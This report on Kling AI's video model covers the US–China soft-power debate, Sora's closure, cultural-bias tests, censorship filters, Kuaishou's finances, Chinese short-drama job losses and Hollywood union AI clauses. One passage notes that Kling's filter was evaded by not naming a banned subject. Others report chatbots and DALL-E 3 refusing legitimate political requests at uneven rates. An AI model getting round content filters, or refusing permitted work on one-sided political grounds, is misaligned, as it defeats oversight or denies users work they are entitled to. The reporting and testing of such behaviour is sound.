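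The new 30-second limit leaves fewer places where two clips have to match, and 数字生命卡兹克 considers 30 seconds close to a complete unit of a scene. Kling AI says that users will later be able to extend a clip several times, up to two minutes. A character's face would then have to stay the same for eight times as long as the longest clip version 3.0 allowed.

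## The case that the launch belongs to US–China competition

A few commentators, and reportedly Romania's ProTV, treated the Chinese video models as part of a contest between China and the United States. The fullest version of this argument is an Asia Society essay published on 18 February 2026. It gives good reasons to expect that cheap AI video will weaken Hollywood's hold on world audiences. Its case that the software's country of origin matters is weaker, and since February Kling seems to have had more trouble from ByteDance than from any American company.

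### The soft-power argument

Soft power is a country's ability to influence others by attraction instead of force or payment. The essay applies the idea to Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 together:

1. For a century, Hollywood films have spread American values, tastes and ambitions around the world.
2. Video persuades faster than text. It also reaches people who can't read, and it is the format that young people everywhere use most.
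3. Hollywood's advantages were high production quality, access to money and worldwide distribution. AI video makes the quality cheap and the money less necessary, and anyone can distribute a film online.
4. Filmmakers will choose the tools that offer the best pictures for the least cost and trouble, and many of those tools are now Chinese.
5. Stories from other countries will therefore take a larger share of the world's attention, and Hollywood will stop being the default.

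The essay's author, who judged three AI film festivals in 2025, thinks American influence could shrink even if American films stay as good and as numerous as they are now. The author doesn't predict that Hollywood will collapse. The author also expects a lot of slop, along with good work from people who could never have afforded a film crew.

The evidence for the fourth step comes from Artificial Analysis's blind rankings. On 15 February, Chinese companies had made five of the top ten text-to-video models and six of the top nine image-to-video models. That is impressive for one country, but half of the text-to-video list came from elsewhere.

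A bigger problem is that most of the argument applies equally to American software. If a model from California let a Nigerian director make a war film for a few thousand dollars, Hollywood would lose the same part of the Nigerian audience. The essay's one reply is that American companies often block their tools in certain countries, so some filmmakers may be able to use only Chinese ones. In those countries, Chinese software would add films that nobody could otherwise have made.

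Erik Barmack had made a similar case in The Ankler in the spring of 2025. During that year's tariff dispute, clips spread online showing obese, exhausted Americans sewing underwear and assembling iPhones. Some showed Donald Trump or Elon Musk on the production line. Barmack called the clips effective satire and Chinese propaganda. He thought they looked as if they had been made with Kling, but acknowledged that the tool was unknown. The message came from whoever wrote the prompts, and a model from another country could probably have produced similar clips. Barmack also noted that China had responded to the tariffs by admitting fewer American films, which reduces Hollywood's audience regardless of AI.

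### Why China might lead in video

The Asia Society essay calls the Chinese lead "structural", meaning that it comes from lasting advantages rather than one good product. The most obvious advantage is data. Kuaishou's app had 409 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025, and they spent more than two hours a day on it. Their videos and viewing choices could help train a model and show what people like. But Google owns YouTube, as the essay acknowledges, and Kuaishou's researchers built the training collection they released in 2024 from YouTube clips, not from videos on Kuaishou's app.

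Chinese companies also release products quickly, study how people use them and retrain their models. Consistent with this, ByteDance went from Seedance 2.0 to 2.5 in about five months, and Kuaishou went from Kling 3.0 to 4.0 in about eight.

The argument about energy is harder to check. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and China has been building power stations on a huge scale. The head of a Chinese data centre company told the essay's author that much of its AI traffic came from American and Middle Eastern customers looking for lower costs. But that is one businessman's remark, and Kling 3.0 was the most expensive model in Everypixel Journal's comparison. Kling also lost about 1.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to a column on DoNews, so its owners partly funded any savings its customers made.

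Looser copyright enforcement may give Chinese companies more footage to train on. In its 2025 report, the US Trade Representative still complained of widespread online piracy in China. The essay notes that this doesn't show what any particular model learned from, and that OpenAI and other American companies let users generate protected characters at first.

The essay's best-supported reason is that American AI companies have put most of their money and prestige into language and coding models, which they see as the route to human-level AI, while Chinese companies have worked harder on video and other practical uses.

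### Sora's closure

OpenAI provided an example within weeks when it announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the Sora model and app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January.

The closure also ended OpenAI's agreement with Disney, which had planned to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion. No money had changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was to be entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee.

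The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* describes an internal memo according to which OpenAI needed the computing power more urgently for its core priorities. A spokesperson told Information Age that the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world, with robotics in mind. So a leading American company gave up a popular video product because it had more valuable uses for its chips, which is consistent with the essay's account of American priorities.

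OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping Sora didn't include Kling or Seedance making better clips, and other American companies kept working on video, including Google, which led Arena's video rankings in early November. OpenAI's exit therefore doesn't show that China had beaten the United States at video. American software, like Chinese software, can also disappear for reasons outside a filmmaker's control. Disney lost access to Sora because of a business decision by OpenAI.

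### Whether the tool shapes the story

If films made with Chinese software carried Chinese attitudes, American influence would face a new kind of competitor. The productions known to have used Kling show little sign of such attitudes. *House of David* is a Bible story, and *Raphael* is Korean science fiction. *Swords Into Plowshares* and *Born of the Tide* draw on Chinese history and culture, but their makers are Chinese and would presumably have chosen such subjects anyway. The sample is small, though, and Kling AI would be unlikely to publicise a film that embarrassed Beijing.

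A model could still influence a film in smaller ways, through the clothes, rooms and gestures it supplies when the director leaves them open. Han, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CultureVidBench*, tested seven video models on 1,000 prompts about objects, customs and ceremonies in 12 countries. For a sample of 168 prompts, three people from each country rated how well the videos represented their own culture. These are the scores for the three commercial models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

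| What the raters judged | Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | HappyHorse-1.0 (Alibaba) | Veo 3.1 Fast (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cultural details | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| No details from other cultures | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Suitable visible writing | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Suitable music and sound | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Kling scored lowest of the three models on every measure, but Alibaba's model, which is also Chinese, scored about the same as Google's. The company that made the model therefore seems to matter more than the country. Kling's low score for writing is also disappointing because the launch promised legible signs, although these prompts asked for banners and inscriptions from many cultures, not advertisements.

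The seven models, four of them Chinese, did better as a group on widely documented cultures such as that of the United States than on those of Ethiopia and Malaysia. This suggests that the Chinese models had learned much from American material, which would count against the idea that they spread a Chinese view of the world. However, the comparison between countries relies on scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, an American model that may recognise American details more easily.

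The test's prompts also named or implied a country, so the results can't show what Kling does when the user leaves the setting open. *CultureScore* (2026), which tested Veo, Alibaba's Wan and an openly available model called LTX-2, found that video models depend heavily on place names to get a culture right. A prompt for "a wedding in Lagos" would probably work better than a description of the same ceremony that doesn't name the place.

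When a prompt doesn't name a place, the model has to default to some setting, and a prompt enhancer like O1's could also add one. Someone could test this by prompting Kling for a family dinner several hundred times without naming a country, then counting how many dinners seem to take place in each one. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Censorship and state ownership

There is better evidence that Kling has blocked certain subjects. Digital Trends reported that when TechCrunch tested the first version in July 2024, it would not generate videos about democracy in China or of President Xi Jinping walking down the street. A prompt about the Tiananmen Square protests also produced an error message. Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* explains that the filter checked the words of the prompt, so users could still make related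 videos by not naming the subject.

That was two and a half years ago, and no comparable test of Kling 3.0 seems to have appeared. The old filter might miss more now that users can upload a photograph instead of naming the subject, though Kuaishou may have added checks on images. Either way, Chinese rules on political content apply to the company, so version 3.0 very likely has such a filter.

Recent chatbot tests show that Chinese companies differ in how they handle these subjects. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 language models, from China and elsewhere, would help with factual statements critical of China, such as ones about the Tiananmen killings. Ten of the 19 handled these requests much like those on any other political topic. At the other extreme, the Chinese model Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often, and its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 prompts before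 the model could answer.

American filters can be uneven too. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China written in simplified Chinese, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. OpenAI may have been trying to avoid political misuse rather than protect any government, but a Chinese satirist would have had the same difficulty getting a picture whatever the motive.

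A test of Kling could distinguish political censorship from general caution by using the method of *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which pairs political requests with non-political ones that are about equally harmful. A generally cautious model would refuse both at similar rates, while a politically censored one would refuse the political requests more often.

A ban on a few Chinese political subjects would not affect most films, but a director making a drama about the 1989 Tiananmen protests would have to film the banned scenes or generate them with another model. The effect on American influence is therefore likely to be narrow. Kling can keep some criticism of the Chinese government out of films, but this doesn't make a Korean or American director's film favourable to that government.

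The Chinese state also owns part of Kuaishou. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds a "golden share", a small stake that usually carries special rights over company decisions. Beijing's state broadcaster bought a minority stake in 2022. Kling also has state-backed investors, including two Beijing funds that joined in July 2026. In September it agreed to add the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as part of a 1.4 billion yuan investment, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026).

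These stakes let officials pressure the company, though the internet regulator could demand a filter without owning shares. No public evidence shows that any of these shareholders has influenced what Kling generates for foreign customers.

A studio may have more reason to worry about its own material, since Kling AI may train on unreleased scenes that a production uploads unless the user objects. A studio would have to consider that risk with any outside supplier, but the Chinese state's stake in Kuaishou also raises the question of whether officials could ask to see the files. No such request is publicly known.

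### Kling's competition in China

Kling's sales suggest that version 3.0 was a commercial success, at least for a while. In January, before the launch, sales were running at just over $300 million a year. By March, after the launch, the annual rate had passed $500 million, according to Yang, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Other causes may have contributed to the increase.

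After that, growth seems to have nearly stopped. A rate of $500 million a year is roughly 280 million yuan a month. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026) reports revenue of a little over 850 million yuan for April to June, or about 283 million a month. Most of the year-on-year growth of more than 200% cited in the headline had happened by March. Brokers expected about 850 million yuan again for July to September, according to the DoNews column.

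If the national explanation is right, Chinese companies should have gained customers after Sora's exit. Yang reports that Kling did for a time, but its monthly sales barely rose, so either few customers moved or Kling lost about as many to other companies. The latter is plausible because Seedance soon dominated the market. Yang reports that Seedance 2.5, released in July, became the first choice of many creators, while Alibaba and MiniMax attracted others with good value for money.

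DoNews puts Seedance's "penetration" of China's short-drama business at nearly 95%. The column doesn't define the term, and a producer who uses Seedance may also use Kling. DoNews also reports that ByteDance plans to spend about 200 billion yuan this year on computing equipment and other long-term investments, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou.

ByteDance is also taking viewers from the Kuaishou app, which helps to pay for Kling. In August, people spent 25% more time on Douyin than a year earlier and 16% less on Kuaishou, according to figures from the bank Nomura that DoNews cites. Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* reports that Kuaishou's revenue fell 11.1% in the third quarter, and that its shares dropped 11.3% the day after it announced the loss. The chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, blamed changes in consumer spending and stronger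 competition, according to ITBear's transcript of the earnings call, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). Research spending, much of it on AI, rose 42%.

By late September, Kuaishou's shares had lost more than 60% of their value in a year, and the company was worth about $17 billion. Kuaishou owns about 68% of Kling, a stake worth roughly $12 billion at July's valuation of $18 billion. At that valuation, only $5 billion would be left for Kuaishou's app, which has more than 400 million daily users, so stock market investors probably thought Kling was worth less than its private backers did.

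The list of backers also suggests that competition within China matters more than competition with the US. Jiang (2026), in *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*, lists Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business among the investors, along with the entertainment companies Huace Film & TV and Mango Investment. (Jiang's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.) TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI raises nearly $3 billion in funding* (2026) names Tencent as one of the leaders of the round. Tencent and Alibaba make video models themselves, so they were funding a competitor. One likely motive is that all these companies compete with ByteDance, which neither report names as an investor. They may also have expected to profit from the Hong Kong share listing that Kling hopes for in 2027.

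State-backed funds may have supported Kling for national reasons, and the national framing also helps explain Kling's political filter. But that framing explains little about why Kling's growth slowed or why Kuaishou lost so much of its value.

Cheng told investors on the same call that Kling's receipts had risen since version 4.0 came out in October, according to DoNews' *Kling 4.0上线后可灵AI流水实现提升，用户规模与ARPPU同步增长*. The report gives no amount, so it is hard to tell whether Kling is winning customers back from Seedance.

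### What Washington has done

No American official appears to have responded to Kling by name. The Asia Society essay recommends that Washington invest in creative AI tools alongside private companies, support open tests of video models and clarify the rules on licensing films for training. It also recommends cooperating with China on watermarks, incident reporting and even energy, and argues that nobody would win an AI arms race. These proposals are milder than the essay's talk of geopolitical consequences might suggest.

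American companies have treated Kling as an ordinary supplier. Adobe offers it to customers, and Amazon has shown series made with it. A government ban could quickly change that. In June 2020, after fighting on its border with China, India banned Kuaishou's app Kwai and 58 other apps over data and privacy. If the US government banned Kling, Jon Erwin and other American filmmakers who use it would have to replace it.

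## What is known about jobs and production costs

People in the Chinese short-drama business have clearly lost work to AI video. From February 2026 companies there filmed far fewer series with real actors, and by July leading actors' pay had fallen by more than half. AI was only part of the reason, because a major platform also withdrew funding from live-action series that month. Most accounts of the change name Seedance 2.0 rather than Kling 3.0. In the United States, actors and writers won new contract terms on AI, which show what they feared but not how many have lost jobs.

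### The $3,000 drama

The best-known cost figure comes from Ang (2026), whose Fortune article *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* reported that some large companies in Hangzhou generate 100-minute dramas for under 20,000 yuan ($2,981). This is a second-hand estimate that Ang took from Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), in which a Beijing producer described what other companies could do. The AI-generated summary on Caixin's page gives many more details but may be unreliable, because its timeline of the short-drama industry includes an unrelated IMF loan to Ukraine.

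At 20,000 yuan for 100 minutes, the price is 200 yuan a minute. According to the same summary, competition has pushed contractors' prices down to that level from 800 to 1,000 yuan a minute. The Hangzhou figure therefore reflects the cheapest end of the market.

A 100-minute drama can just about be made for 20,000 yuan if almost all the money goes on computing and almost none on people. DoNews' *1.6 亿播放赚 39 万*, an opinion column, gives the price of mainstream 720p video models as roughly 0.6 yuan a second. At that rate, 20,000 yuan buys about 33,000 seconds of video, and the drama needs 6,000, so a company could discard four of every five seconds and stay within budget. But one contractor in the column, Shi Yiyuan, agreed to make a 180-minute animated drama for 400 yuan a minute, then spent nearly 800 a minute on computing for the first six episodes because he kept having to redo shots with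 visible mistakes.

Other producers give higher figures for AI dramas, though still far below the cost of filming. In Yicai Global's *China’s Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*, a producer says a filmed drama costs more than 400,000 yuan and an AI one just over 100,000. In China Report's *一人公司、抽卡博弈与AI短剧新战场* (2026), the founder of an AI drama company makes a similar comparison for premium series. The exception is Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*, which covers Zhoutu Culture, a Zhengzhou company that still films with actors.

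| Source | Filmed with actors | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin | 300,000–400,000 yuan in 2025, with a crew of nearly 40 | Under 100,000 yuan, sometimes under 20,000, with fewer than 10 people |
| Yicai Global | Over 400,000 yuan | Just over 100,000 yuan |
| China Report | 2 million yuan for a premium series | 200,000–300,000 yuan |
| Sixth Tone | About 200,000 yuan for one action comedy, under 50,000 for a family drama | Not given |

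Zhoutu's family dramas cost about half as much as the AI drama in Yicai Global's comparison. Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, says AI is good at "making two immortals arguing in the sky, not people arguing outside a village house". Filming a village argument takes a few actors and a house, so AI would save little money. Filming the immortals would take wires, costumes and effects. AI's advantage therefore depends heavily on the story, and an industry-wide average would not show this.

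### One-person companies

Chinese reports use the term "one-person company" for someone who makes AI dramas alone. China Report gives the example of a wedding photographer who works under the name Mx-Shell. He made *Zombie Scavenger*, a three-minute film, in under ten days and spent about 3,000 yuan on computing. The film drew more than ten million views abroad. Not counting his own time, it cost about 1,000 yuan a minute, five times the Hangzhou rate. Local governments are encouraging others to try. A site in Beijing offers such companies free space and help with social insurance, and 20 had moved in by June.

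Some larger studios have the same goal. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes Qidian Interactive in Wuxi, which wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone. Its production software drafts scripts, plans shots and checks whether an episode ends on a strong enough cliffhanger. Former lighting artists, animators and cinematographers are turning what they know into instructions for it. Chen Hao, who built the first version and has worked in visual effects for nearly ten years, said, "I don't like AI, but I was forced to use it." He and his colleagues have kept their jobs, but if the software works as planned, the studio will need fewer people for each drama.

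The new jobs don't pay especially well. People who write prompts and pick out the usable clips call the work "drawing cards", after the random draws in mobile games. China Entrepreneur's *月薪两万的“造脸人”，快被自己造的“脸”淘汰了* (2026) puts their basic pay at 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month in the biggest cities. The salaries of 20,000 yuan or more mentioned online go to people who are in effect directors. The magazine expects better models to replace clip-pickers who know nothing about film-making.

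Independent producers also carry more of the risk than they used to. Platforms once guaranteed a fee per minute of finished drama, which was enough for many small teams to make a profit. By June, according to the AI film-maker Kong Defei in China Report, the guarantee had fallen to 500 to 700 yuan a minute even for many projects that platforms graded above the ordinary level, and the rest of the income depended on how many people watched.

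### Actors, extras and crews

The short-drama business employed about 690,000 people directly in 2025 and generated 2.03 million jobs in all, according to Peking University estimates published by the World Internet Conference (2026). No comparable count exists for 2026, so it is not known how many of those jobs have been lost. Reporters have instead collected figures on pay, days of work and the number of shoots.

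Reports on actors' work are bleak. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) says actors' pay had fallen by July, citing the state broadcaster CCTV. CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* (2026) follows a 24-year-old actor in Hengdian, the town with China's largest film studios.

| Group | Before | In 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
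| Leading actors | Not given | Pay down by more than 50% | Chen, citing CCTV |
| Mid-level actors | Not given | Pay down by more than 80% on average | Chen, citing CCTV |
| Extras in Hengdian | 150 yuan a day | 70–80 yuan a day | China Entrepreneur |
| One actor in Hengdian | 25 days' work a month in spring | 7 days in June | CNN |
| One actor in Zhengzhou | About 20,000 yuan a month | About 5,000 yuan | Sixth Tone |
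| Staff at Zhoutu | Over 500 at the 2025 peak | About 200 | Sixth Tone |

Luo Haoyu, the actor in Zhengzhou, had been on set as many as 28 days a month, but he worked 20 days in total in the three months after the Spring Festival in mid-February. Others have left for different work, including playing martial arts heroes for tourists at theme parks.

Most of these comparisons start from an unusually busy year. Actors and crews told CNN that they routinely worked 18 to 20 hours a day during the boom, and some extras earned as little as 10 yuan an hour. Li Jun, a director at Zhoutu, told Sixth Tone that she urged actors to carry heart medication. Going from 28 days of work a month to 14 might have been good for an actor's health, but six or seven days don't pay enough to live on.

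Zhoutu's records show that it was making as many as 200 dramas a month and now makes about 30. Li says a drama that would have taken seven or eight days last year now takes three, and that each crew has lost about ten stunt and effects jobs, leaving around 30 people. If her figures applied to every production, the company's crew work would have fallen from about 60,000 person-days a month (200 dramas, 40 people, seven and a half days) to 2,700. Most of that fall comes from making fewer dramas, much of the rest from shorter shoots, and the least from smaller crews.

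Li said AI replaced wire work in the opening shot of her latest drama, in which the hero falls from the sky. Last year the crew would have hung the actor on wires for at least half a day. This time he lay face down on a stone table in front of a small green screen, and the crew used AI to add the clouds and the descent. The shot took less than half an hour, and she estimates that it saved about 10,000 yuan, or 5% of the budget.

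Zhoutu offered many of its directors AI work, a choice most actors have not had. Li says the work paid about 30% less. Of the roughly ten directors she knew who faced the choice, eight accepted. Li refused because she finds working with actors, cameras and lights more satisfying.

### What else was happening in February

The number of live-action shoots is a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than the usual measure, AI's share of new dramas. According to China Entrepreneur, shoots were down by three quarters on the year before. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, found that AI had generated more than 95% of the 128,000 dramas released in the first quarter of 2026, but this share exaggerates the effect on jobs. By the research firm DataEye's count, only 55% of the AI dramas released that quarter imitated live action, and most of the others were animated. AI dramas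 are also so cheap that companies can release them in bulk and hope for a hit. In 2025, 0.16% of them became hits.

The published totals also conflict. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI dramas a day in the first half of the year, or roughly 290,000. About 168,000 of those would have come out in the second quarter. The association put AI's share of that quarter's dramas at 64%, so the other 36% would be more than 90,000 dramas made without AI, up from about 6,000 in the previous quarter. Nobody has reported a recovery on that scale, so the two sources must be counting different things. One may include dramas that platforms later rejected or removed. Douyin took down more than 70,000 low-quality AI dramas in the spring.

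Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama platform, put 2.5 billion yuan into the business in 2025, according to Caixin. It guaranteed contractors 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title, enough to cover a typical budget. In late February 2026, a few weeks after Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 came out, it cancelled those guarantees for mid-sized live-action companies. Many of them would have stopped filming after losing that money even if AI video had not improved.

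The two causes are hard to separate because each probably strengthened the other. An internal review at ByteDance had found the incentives too broad, and Hongguo had set ambitious profit targets, so it had reasons to spend less apart from AI. But it could cut live-action funding more easily when AI producers were ready to fill its catalogue.

Later events suggest that funding mattered a great deal. In May, ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan for live-action dramas, and six major platforms announced plans to invest at least 6 billion. Live-action output recovered in the second quarter, even though AI video had not become worse or more expensive. But some of the recovery came from shelved projects, and Caixin describes only a slight improvement, limited to premium series and very cheap ones.

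Some of the decline may also predate both models. A producer told China Report that bookings for mid-level actors had been dwindling since the end of 2025, and blamed bored audiences and an oversupply of dramas as well as AI. The government has since voiced support for live-action work. Jiang (2026), in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas*, reported in November that the broadcasting regulator wanted people to review every drama in full before release. This would add a labour cost that the cheapest AI producers can least afford.

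### What a usable minute costs with Kling

A failed clip costs as much as a good one, so the price of a second of video means little without the usable share, the fraction of generated material good enough to keep:

cost of a usable minute = 60 × price per generated second ÷ usable share

Kling AI's July guide, *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* (2026), prices 100 credits at $0.62 on the Ultra plan and $1.33 on the Standard plan. In February, a second of 1080p video with sound took 12 credits, which would cost 7.4 to 16 cents at those prices. Companies that connect their own software to Kling pay by the second, and CostBench's *All Kling API Plans & Pricing* lists 11.2 cents for 720p with sound, before bulk discounts of 10 to 30%.

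The share of generated clips that are usable varies much more than the price. China Report says that users get one good result in every three to ten tries, depending on luck. invideo's *What percentage of AI-generated video clips are actually usable* (2026) documents a three-minute animated episode for which two people generated 164 clips and kept 41, or one in four. They used only about five seconds of each 15-second clip they kept, so the finished episode contained one in every 12 seconds they generated. Those clips came from Seedance 2.0, and invideo sells access to several video models. Diane Shorthouse's figure for *Minibots*, one usable version in 20, is the most relevant to Kling.

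| Share kept | Reported by | Usable minute, Ultra plan | Usable minute, Standard plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | China Report, at best | $13 | $29 |
| 1 in 4 | invideo, counting clips | $18 | $38 |
| 1 in 10 | China Report, at worst | $45 | $96 |
| 1 in 12 | invideo, counting seconds | $54 | $115 |
| 1 in 20 | Shorthouse | $89 | $192 |

Video in 4K costs 30 credits a second, which makes every figure two and a half times as high.

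With Kling 3.0 on the Ultra plan, a company could generate a 100-minute drama for under $3,000 if it kept at least 15% of the footage. It would need about 480,000 credits, more than 18 times the plan's monthly allowance. A team as selective as Shorthouse's would spend about $9,000. Producers could therefore make the cheapest short dramas with Kling only if they accepted many imperfect shots.

These sums cover the generated video and nothing else. A producer also has to pay for:

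- the script, and any rights to the novel behind it
- character designs and reference pictures, at 7 to 14 yuan for a high-quality still according to Kong
- choosing, editing and joining the clips
- music, sound mixing and any replacement voices
- compositing and corrections
- wages for everyone involved, including the people who watch the rejected clips

The three-minute episode cost $950, or about $315 a minute. The same 2,460 seconds of video would have cost between $183 and $393 at Kling's prices. invideo gives no breakdown, so part of the difference may be due to a higher price for Seedance.

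Computing costs far more when standards are high. Kong says the computing for an excellent film of 20-odd seconds costs 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. That is at least 100 times the Hangzhou rate.

Costs other than video generation may be small for cheap short dramas. An animation director told Caixin that generation makes up more than 95% of the cost of an AI short drama. For a feature film, the other costs are nearly the whole budget. At $192 a minute, the clips for a 90-minute film would cost about $17,000, which is less than one American animator's annual pay, and *Minibots* has a team of 80 to 100. A higher share of usable clips would save such a production very little on credits, but it could save much more on wages if people spent less time checking and redoing shots. The studios' estimate for *House of David*, three times what Jon Erwin says he spent, would also have been mostly for people,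 sets and time.

### What the American contracts require

SAG-AFTRA's new agreement with the major film and television studios runs from July 2026 to June 2030. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* lists rules on AI-generated actors among the contract's biggest additions. The contract distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a real performer, from a "synthetic", which looks human but doesn't resemble any identifiable person.

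According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio that wants to generate a performer instead of hiring an actor has to notify the union and bargain. It can use the synthetic performer only if this brings "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and a digital replica of one. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than an actor would have earned. A bartender with two lines would be hard to justify. A studio could make a better case for a stunt that would kill a human, but the union would then ask why a replica of a paid stunt performer couldn't do it.

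The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union had been expected to ask for something simpler, a payment into a fund equal to what an actor would have earned, but that the studios would not consider it. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and hopes that the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. That may work for a small part in a series with a tight schedule, but a studio planning a film around a synthetic lead could plan for the extra month.

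The rules on digital replicas of actors are firmer. A studio that builds a replica from footage of an actor must now meet the same requirements as if it had scanned the actor. If an actor supplies their own replica, the studio must pay at least the daily minimum, plus any residuals (later payments for reuse) that a live performance would earn. From July 2027, a studio will also need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a replica. During a strike, studios can't use replicas in place of actors who could refuse to work.

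The writers' agreement changes less. Members of the Writers Guild of America ratified it in April by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). It keeps the terms the guild won in 2023. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says those terms require companies to tell writers when material they receive includes AI work, and prevent companies from forcing writers to use AI tools. According to the WGA summary, a company must also notify the guild if it licenses scripts, or productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment.

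### What the contracts leave out

Actors have a similar right to notice when a studio licenses their performances for AI training. Neither union gained a guaranteed share of the money or the power to refuse a licence. The actors' clause covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for public commercial systems, so a studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to give notice. The right to notice also doesn't help when a company trains on films without a licence, as the studios accused ByteDance of doing.

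The writers' and actors' agreements bind only the companies that are party to them, which the writers' WGA (2026) memorandum lists in an attachment for its own agreement. Filming abroad does not by itself release a studio from its obligations, and the actors' contract includes rules for swapping public holidays at foreign locations. But neither a Hangzhou company that generates a drama on its own account nor a Korean director using Kling has any obligations to either union, even if Americans watch the result.

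Short dramas are the format in which AI has replaced the most acting work in China, and actors who work on them in the United States also have especially weak protection. If a major studio starts making short dramas on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss conditions. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate alone. Until then, rates are open to negotiation.

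VFX artists, editors and camera crews are outside both contracts. Some have other unions and some have none.

### Telling AI apart from other causes in Hollywood

American writers were short of work before these contracts took effect. According to the WGA summary, an "industry contraction" has reduced the number of jobs and strained the guild's health fund. The summary does not link the contraction to AI. This omission is weak evidence that AI was not the cause, since the passage is about health costs, but a union with a grievance against AI had a strong reason to mention any link.

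Two studio sources told TheWrap that their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, so AI-generated actors probably explain little of the acting work lost at the major studios by then. The studios had an interest in saying this, because it was also their reason for refusing the compensation payment. The same conclusion doesn't extend to effects work, since *House of David* was already using AI in hundreds of shots.

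Employment figures for the United States or Europe could not by themselves show whether AI is eliminating film jobs, because they count lost jobs without recording the cause. Three comparisons would help identify it. If studios are spending less, the number of productions should fall. If work is moving overseas, jobs lost in Los Angeles should reappear somewhere else. If AI is replacing people, each production should employ fewer of them, wherever it is made. Researchers could also ask effects artists whether they have seen software take over particular tasks, although an artist who isn't hired may never learn why.

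Even those comparisons would miss some effects. Zhoutu's crews shrank by only about a quarter, but AI dramas may have helped end many of its other productions. AI can also affect where filming takes place. Generated backgrounds could make it easier to bring filming home, as *House of David* partly did.

### Which jobs, and which model

The evidence of job losses is strongest for Chinese short-drama actors and extras. It is thinner for directors and for stunt, lighting and effects workers, where most of it comes from individual cases, and there is very little on writers, editors or composers. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reports that synthetic performers have begun to appear in Chinese advertising, which suggests that the losses could spread to commercial work. Feature films and expensive television employ people differently, so a drop in demand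 for extras paid 150 yuan a day doesn't show what will happen to Hollywood effects supervisors.

None of these figures shows the effect of Kling 3.0 alone. The detailed reports from Zhengzhou and Wuxi both name Seedance 2.0 as the model that changed producers' plans, and it came out so soon after Kling 3.0 that monthly figures can't separate their effects. Kong lists Kling among the tools that producers used to animate still pictures, though he says Seedance 2.0 made this method outdated. Kling AI told Fortune that 70% of its revenue comes from outside China, which leaves at most 30% for Chinese short dramas and its other customers in China.

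A production company's own records could give a better estimate of how much work has shifted to Kling, if they show which model made each clip and which live-action shoots the company cancelled as a result.
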